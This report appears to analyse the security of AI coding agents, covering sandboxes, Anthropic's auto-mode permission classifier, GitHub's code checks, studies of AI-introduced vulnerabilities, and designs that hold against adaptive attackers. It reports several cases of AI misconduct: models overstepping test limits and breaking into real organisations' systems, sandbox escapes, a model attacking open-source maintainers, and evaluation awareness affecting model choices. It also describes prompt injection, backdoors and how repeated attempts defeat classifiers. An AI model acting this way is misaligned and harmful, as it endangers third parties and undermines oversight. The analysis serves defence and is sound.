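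Anthropic's proxy now accepts only requests that carry the machine's own session token. The company also no longer treats an approved address as merely a safe destination, because approving an address lets the agent do anything that can be done there. For example, a team that lets its agent reach a public code-sharing site also lets it publish the team's code there.

Other flaws came from bad timing. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Three reported vulnerabilities let code from the project run before the developer had answered. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading the project's settings.

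In these cases the standard isolation tools worked and the software that Anthropic had built around them failed, which is a good reason to prefer well-tested components to custom ones. But buyers can't easily tell which kind a product uses. Willison (2026), who praised Anthropic's post, complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

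### Asking the user every time

Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This can work because most of its users are developers, who can read a command and judge what it will do. But they have to keep reading the requests, and there may be dozens or hundreds a day.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users' other habits are stronger evidence. They reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no when they think about the question. And 62% have either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

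Commands that stay inside a sandbox need no approval, so the user sees fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. However, a user can still approve a command to run outside the sandbox, so careless approval can undo the protection.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, here a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Anthropic describes these steps:

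1. A separate detector scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output. If the text looks like prompt injection, the detector adds a warning for the agent.
2. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project. Users can exempt other commands, but auto mode ignores exemptions broad enough to let the agent run any code.
3. For everything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
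4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and may allow it.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, including deleting data, sending it outside the project and turning off logging. The classifier can still allow many of these actions if the user has clearly requested them. However, according to Anthropic, a newer rule bars it from approving the sending of code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

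Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases where an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both decisions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because an agent that runs for hours would otherwise trigger false alarms constantly.

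Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is the least certain. It is based on about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only cases that an employee or a later check had noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks. Unstated security policies pose a similar problem, because the right answer depends on what the owner wants and the owner hasn't said.

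### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic compared the classifier with people before making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a mock environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

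Anthropic reports the totals and the two cases in which only one side blocked the command. Subtraction gives the rest of this table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

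The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second layer. Together, they and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

The study is large, both sides judged the same commands, and the testers didn't know what the vendor was measuring. But the testers were working on somebody else's mock project with none of their own files at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own work. The swapped command was also unrelated to what the agent was doing, which probably made it easier to catch for a classifier that compares actions with the user's request. Real overreach tends to look like sensible problem-solving. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for either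 side, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and the same announcement says that business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more pull requests. The announcement doesn't name the vendor or the commands, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Still, even if developers at their own machines stopped such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate.

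The result therefore supports replacing habitual clicking with a classifier, but it gives much less support for replacing careful review, which the study didn't test. Anthropic wrote earlier that auto mode is "arguably" a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and the company still recommends checking high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

### Evidence from real sessions and planted instructions

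Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users choose the mode themselves. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviews an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when he changes live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because the work is riskier.

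Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

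Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is good for users but provides almost no evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permission checks off. The attacks then succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about two attempts out of 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Against GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer seems to have made a large difference there. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

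Checking for the user's consent doesn't help when the user unknowingly passes on the attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague ordinary-looking instructions to paste into Claude Code, including a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a check for the user's consent would not have flagged it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and network addresses Claude could access would have stopped the attack, and describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Auto mode's newer rule against sending secrets outside might stop such a request, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does.

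### Three products, three defaults

Companies that sell coding agents have combined these controls differently.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's machine | GitHub Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Developer's machine | Developer's machine | GitHub's servers |
| File limits | Optional sandbox | Changes only in the project folder | Sandbox |
| Internet access | Classifier decides, unless the sandbox is on | Off | Approved addresses only |
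| If the agent needs more | Classifier decides | User decides | GitHub blocks the request and adds a warning to the pull request |

Codex has the stricter defaults of the two agents that run on a developer's machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs commands offline and asks for permission only to exceed a limit. Codex's web searches use stored copies of pages, which reduces its exposure to newly planted instructions. Users can have a second model answer the permission requests, but OpenAI says this does not change the sandbox. The cloud version makes passwords and keys available while it installs a project's libraries, then removes them before the agent starts work.

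Claude Code's defaults rely more on a model's judgement, so a company that uses auto mode should also turn on the sandbox, particularly on machines that hold credentials.

GitHub's agent runs on GitHub's servers, so it can't damage a developer's laptop. GitHub says the agent's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its command line. It doesn't cover the steps that set up the project or the outside tools that companies connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may get past the firewall, which "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". Administrators can switch it on for a whole organisation, but by default each project decides, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

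### What researchers have and haven't tested

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on what happens when an agent's decisions reach the operating system. Five propose ways of isolating agents, and six propose finer-grained permissions, such as access that expires when a subtask ends. None tests an isolation method and a permission system on the same attacks, so nobody can say which stops more of them or how much a company gains by using both.

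Most of the papers also test defences against attacks that their own authors designed. Two that looked at real-world practice had much less encouraging results. One examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub, and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were easy to get around, depending on the method. Such lists fail because many different commands can have the same effect. A list may still stop a simple accident, but an agent with no ill intent may get around it while looking for another way to finish its task.

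Another gap is overreach, the unrequested actions that auto mode targets. None of the permission systems in the review addresses it, because the agent already has permission for the action and uses that permission at the wrong time. In a benchmark with 500 scenarios, Claude Code never took unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement. Stating the limits in every request takes almost no effort, although Rashidi suspects that the agent is responding to the sentence itself rather than working out the limits of its task.

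Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and eight of his 17 categories contain only one paper, so some of the gaps may be smaller than they look. But the products' weaknesses are well documented. He confirmed that the US vulnerability database lists two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's start-up process. In May 2026, contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, another coding agent.

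The papers on permissions also assume that whoever sets the limits gets them right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which that didn't happen. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

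### When the sandbox has a hole

In those tests, only the model's own restraint could have prevented the harm. Developers can measure that restraint by deliberately weakening a sandbox and watching what a model does. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is less prone to breaking out of sandboxes than earlier versions.

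One of those earlier versions, Mythos 5, overstepped its limits in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave the model a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is not a rate to expect from ordinary programming, because the exercise asked for hacking and the testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

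The improvement in Mythos 5.2 suggests that developers can make models more restrained. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), and the new model may behave better partly because it recognises when it is being tested. In a separate audit, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested and let that affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

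A model that seldom tries to use a stray credential is a useful safeguard against configuration mistakes, but keeping the credential out of the sandbox is safer. Even rare lapses add up when a large company runs an agent thousands of times.

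## What do deployed coding assistants check, and what does it cost developers?

Sandboxes and approval steps limit what an agent does while it works, but somebody still has to check the code it delivers. GitHub's checks are the best documented among widely used coding agents, but the company has published much less about how well the checks work. Most of that evidence comes from studies of public code and of companies that use coding agents.

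### GitHub's checks and automatic repairs

Since October 2025, GitHub's Copilot agent has run four security and quality checks on the code it writes: CodeQL, a library check, a search for exposed secrets and a review by a model (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). The agent lists any resulting fixes in the pull request summary. Every paid Copilot plan includes the checks.

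The checks take time to run. In March 2026 GitHub began letting project administrators switch off individual checks, and gave slow CodeQL analysis as one example of why they might. In April it started running the checks at the same time instead of one after another, which cut the total time by 20%, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). If the four checks had taken equally long, this could have saved up to 75%, so one check, most likely CodeQL, probably accounts for most of the wait. If so, a team in a hurry would save the most time by switching off CodeQL, the check that looks for vulnerabilities in the code itself.

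Since June 2026, GitHub has applied each project's existing Copilot settings to the checks for outside agents too. A project that had turned CodeQL off for Copilot therefore has it off for those agents as well.

In July 2026 GitHub released a preview of automatic repair for alerts about code already in a project, described in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). A developer assigns an alert to Copilot, which reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the analysis. If the alert is still there, Copilot tries again. It then opens a draft pull request for a person to review. Writing the fix typically takes two to four minutes. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) describes a similar feature, added in September, that handles up to 25 code quality problems at once.

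Rerunning the scanner shows that the alert is gone, but the vulnerability may still be there. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, scanner feedback removed alerts far more reliably than it removed flaws. A reviewer should therefore ask for a test in which an attack works on the old code and fails on the new code.

GitHub's announcements contain only one result for the checks on new code. In June 2026 GitHub wrote that the checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October. It didn't say how many pull requests it had checked, so the rate could be one problem in fifty pull requests or one in ten thousand. Because GitHub called the problems "potential", some may have been false alarms. GitHub also didn't report in its announcements how often a fix broke working code, how often people later found flaws in code that had passed, or how many projects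 have switched a check off.

GitHub gives the time per fix for its automatic repair tool but no success rate. In 2024, it claimed that an earlier repair tool could deal with more than two-thirds of the alerts it supported "with little or no editing" (McKay, *GitHub's AI Will Now Scan and Automatically Fix Bugs*). That tool suggested fixes rather than working through the project as an agent, so its figure is a poor guide to the new tool's success rate.

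### Seventy-eight vulnerabilities with an AI signature

A research lab at Georgia Tech, an American university, tries to count the vulnerabilities that AI tools have introduced into public software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 for the period from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, and rated 43 of them high or critical. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the lab finds them:

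1. It collects advisories, the public notices that announce vulnerabilities.
2. It looks for the code change that fixed each vulnerability.
3. It searches the project's history for the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines.
4. It checks whether that earlier change carries the signature of one of 40 AI tools, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author.
5. A language model judges whether the change really caused the vulnerability.

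The lab had collected 46,831 advisories, but it could trace only the 24% that came with a fix, or about 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those. The method can't detect AI code without a signature, so 0.7% is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused.

Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, described the count as a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao cited OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. AI seems to have written much of OpenClaw, but most traces of AI use are gone, and the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI caused even half of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, that project would have more AI-caused vulnerabilities than the Radar's whole list.

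OpenClaw also accounts for much of what the Radar does find, with five of the ten most recent entries in the March list. In one, the program recognised approved users by their display names, which people can change, instead of a fixed ID. This is an access control flaw, a type the leading models seldom avoided in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. It could have risen because AI tools wrote more code, because more of the tools left a signature in it, or because people looked harder for its flaws. The increase doesn't show that AI-written code became less secure, because nobody knows how much of it there was each month.

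### Scanning what agents have already written

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public projects. Each commit carried an explicit trace of an AI tool. The researchers ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit, and counted the problems that appeared only afterwards on lines the commit had changed.

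Semgrep, which checked for security problems, raised 22,687 new alerts in 5,142 commits (1.7% of the total). One alert identified a real vulnerability in Microsoft's data-formulator project. Copilot had written code that put a user-supplied table name straight into a database query, and the code stayed there for several weeks before a maintainer rewrote it.

Many of the other alerts may be harmless. One rule about building file paths produced 38% of them, and Liu and colleagues say they also count insecure patterns that nobody can currently exploit. The precision of the security alerts is essentially unknown. Liu and colleagues checked 99 randomly chosen problems by hand and judged 86% to be real, but most of the problems concerned untidy code. Less than 5% were security alerts, so the sample probably contained only about five of them.

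The AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. A growing project would probably accumulate alerts whoever wrote the code, so this ratio sounds worse than it is. The study covered only AI commits, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better.

They also found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the project. More than half of those were under three months old, and the figure covers every kind of problem, so it doesn't measure how long vulnerabilities last.

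Smaller studies seem to disagree about how often agents change a project's security, largely because they counted different things. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 Semgrep alerts in 675 pull requests by agents, but it looked only at security-related changes, where alerts are more likely. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, which attract no discussion, left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged. It measured the net change, so a pull request that removed one vulnerability and added another would count as having no effect.

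### Earlier models and real conversations

Research on older models has the same difficulties. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 GitHub files that their owners credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. They found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of the files. However, 39% of the files they collected were documentation, which is unlikely to contain security weaknesses. If the 87.9% includes the documentation and none of it had a weakness, about a fifth of the other files did.

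In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) ran four scanners on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from conversations in which developers had asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for help and later shared the results. From the alerts, they selected 114 files to check by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of them.

That is 2.1% of the code samples, far below the failure rates in benchmarks. But the true number of vulnerabilities is almost certainly higher, because the samples averaged 19 lines, many were fragments that wouldn't compile, and the researchers examined only files that a scanner had flagged, at most one per conversation.

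The models had written 31 of the vulnerable passages and the users 25. Belozerov and colleagues conclude that a model's code is about as likely to be vulnerable as a developer's. The counts alone don't support this, because they don't show how much code each group wrote. The models' code was much safer if they wrote ten times as much as the users, and much less safe if they wrote half as much. In the team's first experiment, on a smaller set of files, the split was 22 to 10, and they concluded the opposite.

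### Finding a fair comparison

A fair comparison between AI and human code requires knowing which code AI wrote. Signatures are the usual evidence, but developers can remove them or never turn them on. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) adds that developers declare this information themselves, and that a tool can share its name with a person. Liu and colleagues confirmed the AI signature in all 99 commits they could check, so false signatures seem rare. Missing signatures are the larger problem because they place AI code in the human group.

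Researchers can also use a detector to guess from the code itself whether AI wrote it. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) does this and attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people. In tests, 71.6% of the code that the detector labelled as AI-written was AI-written, and it recognised 72.2% of the AI code. These figures and its overall accuracy of 71.8% imply that it mislabelled about 29% of human code as AI-written. At that error rate, it would attribute about 71% of the vulnerabilities to people even if people had written all of them, so we can learn almost nothing about AI from the result.

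Even if every commit is correctly attributed to an agent or a person, the results depend on which human code the agents are compared with. People now write code with AI assistance, and *Agent or Human?* (2026) warns that if agents are compared with older human commits, a broader change in how everyone works could be mistaken for an effect of the agents. It is better to compare agents and people in the same projects during the same period.

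*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, within the same projects, developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. The study also checked who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. For all three agents examined, that change came from the agent less often than its share of the project's commits would predict.

This is some of the best evidence that agents don't fill projects with bugs, but the measure counts only fixes that people made, so it misses any bug that Claude Code wrote and a developer then asked it to repair. It also covers bugs in general, most of which are not vulnerabilities. Experiments that give an AI assistant to only some programmers would avoid the attribution problem, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two well-known ones reached partly conflicting conclusions.

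### Four alarms for every real bug

Checking code costs developers time, and false alarms waste much of it. The number of alerts a team reads for each real flaw is

1 / precision

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time developers spend on scanner alarms at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Developers there review every alarm from the company's own scanner. Of 433 alarms in Tencent's advertising software, 105 were real bugs, a precision of 24%, so developers reviewed about 4.1 alarms per real bug. Each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes, which means they spent 41 to 82 minutes per real bug, about three quarters of it on false alarms. The alarms concerned missing values, reads or writes outside an array, and division by zero, which are often reliability problems rather than vulnerabilities.

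A team can't assume a scanner's benchmark precision will hold for its own code, because precision falls when flaws are rare. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, Semgrep flagged 54% of the insecure programs and about 31% of the secure ones. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 programs.

| Insecure programs | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Precision | Alerts per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
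| 390 (as in the study) | 211 | 189 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 54 | 279 | 16% | 6.2 |
| 20 | 11 | 304 | 3% | 29 |

In the last row, a team taking Tencent's 10 to 20 minutes per alert would spend roughly five to ten hours for each real flaw found, and the scanner would still miss nine of the 20 flaws. This calculation is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the study's tasks were all security-sensitive, which made false alarms from Semgrep more likely. But it shows why developers who were happy with a scanner in a trial may stop reading its alerts in daily use.

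Language models can help filter the alerts. Combining a model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of Tencent's false alarms. If the filter kept all 105 real bugs, removing 94% would leave about 20 false alarms, or 1.2 alarms in total per real bug. Du and colleagues say it kept most of the real bugs. Across all the model-based methods they tested, checking an alarm cost at most 12 cents and took under two minutes on average. Some of the researchers had developed the best-performing method, so a test by another company would be useful.

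However, models also raise false alarms. Belozerov and colleagues gave three models one line of code that printed a fixed message and had no real security problem. GPT-4.1 reported at least two weaknesses, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four.

GitHub's design spares developers much of this reading because the agent handles the alerts before a person sees the code. But the agent still gets false alarms, and it may change correct code to clear them, as the models did when they removed a network setting that their applications needed. A developer may then have to work out why a feature has stopped working, instead of wasting 15 minutes on a false alarm.

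### Twice the code, half the careful review

Automatic checks miss many flaws, so companies still rely on people to review the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to that review when agents write most of the code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

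The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, active developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

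| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the total grew so much that the number of such pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands during long sessions, and reviewers under similar pressure may behave the same way, though an approval without comment isn't necessarily careless.

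After the first human review, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This delay probably matters more to developers than the few minutes an automatic repair takes.

People may also be focusing on the wrong changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that about 4% of more than 33,000 pull requests by agents were security-related. Reviewers took longer over these and accepted fewer of them. This caution makes sense, but a vulnerability can just as easily arrive in a change that seems unrelated to security, such as Kimi-K3's YAML importer. *The Quiet Contributions* found that a silent pull request's effect on the number of detected vulnerabilities made no difference to whether the project accepted it.

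### Would a revert reveal a vulnerability?

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and it didn't rise when individual developers began using AI. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and incidents don't lead to reverts.

Reverts are an especially poor measure of security because developers usually revert a change when it has visibly broken something, and a vulnerable program can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. Kimi-K3's importer passed every functional test, so nobody would have had a reason to revert it. Developers who discover a vulnerability may also prefer to patch it, especially if other code depends on the change. The maintainer of data-formulator, for example, removed the unsafe database query by rewriting the code. A steady revert rate is therefore decent evidence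 that AI didn't cause a wave of broken features, but almost no evidence about vulnerabilities.

The company could learn more by tracing every vulnerability it finds back to the pull request that introduced it. Its internal label already marks the pull requests it attributes to AI, but 90% carry that label, so the rest are probably unusual and make a poor comparison group. It could instead pick random pull requests from before and after the change, and have security experts attack both sets without knowing which is which. This would measure whether the new way of working produces less secure code, but it couldn't separate the effect of the AI tools from that of the weaker review.

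### Who pays for the checks?

GitHub doesn't charge extra for checking its agent's new code, but it does charge for automatic repair, which replaced a free button that suggested fixes. Each repair uses computing time and AI credits, GitHub's unit for billing model use. While automatic repair is in preview, GitHub doesn't list these credits separately from other Copilot use, so a team can't easily tell what its repairs cost.

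Writing code with AI has also become expensive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19, excluding other AI tools and reviewers' time. Extra rounds of scanner feedback add to the cost, though the amount varies widely between methods.

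Skipping human review to save money is tempting at these prices. Late in the study, the company began automatically approving some pull requests after only an AI review. This can be sensible for a change to a help page, but it is much riskier for code that handles logins, uploads or customer data, where the right behaviour may depend on a policy that only people at the company know.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Companies should do the same for changes that skip a scanner. A team that switches off CodeQL because it is slow could still run it overnight, which would find the same flaws a few hours later without making anyone wait.

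## Which layered designs hold up against an attacker who adapts?

A company can estimate how many vulnerabilities will ship by accident if it knows how often its agents write vulnerable code and how often its checks miss it. That estimate does not hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, tries repeatedly and changes approach after each failure.

Suppose two very different checkers together miss only 7% of accidental flaws, so that about seven of every 100 mistakes agents make get past both. For an attacker, that rate affects only how long it takes to find a flaw that both checkers miss. Once the attacker has found one, it will get through every time, in every project that relies on those checkers.

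An accidental flaw may also go unnoticed for years, which gives the company a chance to find it first, but an attacker who plants a flaw knows about it from the first day.

### Four places to attack

An attacker can reach a coding pipeline through the model's training data, the libraries a project uses, the text an agent reads, and the code outsiders submit for review.

Training data is the hardest to check afterwards. Developers collect much of it from public sources, so outsiders can add to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes the institute's research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which suggests that planting a backdoor this way may be easier than people had believed. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen, so ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger it. A scanner or reviewer may still catch the code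 it produces.

Dependency scanners can't flag a malicious package that nobody has reported. Its code can do harm as soon as it runs, and its documentation can contain a prompt injection.

According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), a coding assistant that reads hostile documentation or code might write insecure code, import malicious packages, or send out private data. A sandbox can stop the assistant from sending out data but not from writing insecure code.

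Outsiders can also submit malicious code openly and hope that a project's maintainers accept it, and AI models can do the same. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes AI Security Institute simulations in which the model went beyond its assignment and attacked open-source projects. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the researchers didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Its methods included first earning the developers' trust with legitimate contributions, so a contributor's good record is a poor reason to skip a review.

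The model that writes a company's code could also secretly do worse work on purpose, and the AI Security Institute has tested ten methods for detecting this.

### Ten attempts at a good filter

If a filter stops a share q of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − qⁿ

For a filter that stops 89% of attempts, ten attempts give the attacker a chance of 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%.

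| Share of attempts stopped | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 11% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the auto mode classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, but nobody had adapted those commands to get past it. It could stop a much smaller share against an attacker who adapts.

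Real attempts are not independent. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, repeating a failed attempt achieves nothing, so the formula overstates the danger. But an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts, and the formula then understates the danger.

Limiting the number of attempts helps the defender. Auto mode stops making decisions on its own after three blocks in a row, which in this calculation lowers the attacker's chance from 69% to about 30%. When there is no user to ask, Claude Code ends the process. But the limit applies to each session separately, and an attacker who plants text on a popular web page may reach thousands of sessions.

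### A hardened network for $168

Persisting with an attack used to take many hours of a skilled person's time, but the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network, Zero Energy, is the hardest the institute has built and has no deliberately planted way in.

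Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs.

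The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' networks, that no security team was watching it, and that a setup error gave the models extra internal access at the start. The test was also run on a network rather than a coding pipeline, so it provides no success rate for attacks on code review. The test does show that a defence can't count on attackers giving up after a few failures.

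Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The centre says that AI makes attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that none of the weaknesses exploited are new. An earlier article, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), reports that several companies' models reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Familiar precautions, such as keeping credentials away from agents, are therefore still worthwhile.

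### Four designs, one attacker

The table compares four ways to build a coding pipeline, each adding to the one above it. No experiment has compared all four, so the entries are inferences from how the parts work and from tests of individual parts.

| Design | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can influence | Do retries help? | What a failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | The model's behaviour, if it is on public sale | Training data and anything the agent reads | Yes, and the attacker can practise in private | Everything the agent can reach, and vulnerable code in the product |
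| Model with a scanner in its own loop | Also the scanner's rules, if they are public | Also how the agent responds to alerts, and perhaps whether the scan runs | Yes, and each alert is a hint | The same |
| The same, with separate checks that the agent can't see or alter | Mostly whether a change or action got through | The submitted code, but not the checks | Less, especially if the number of attempts is limited | Flaws that every check misses, and harm done before a check runs |
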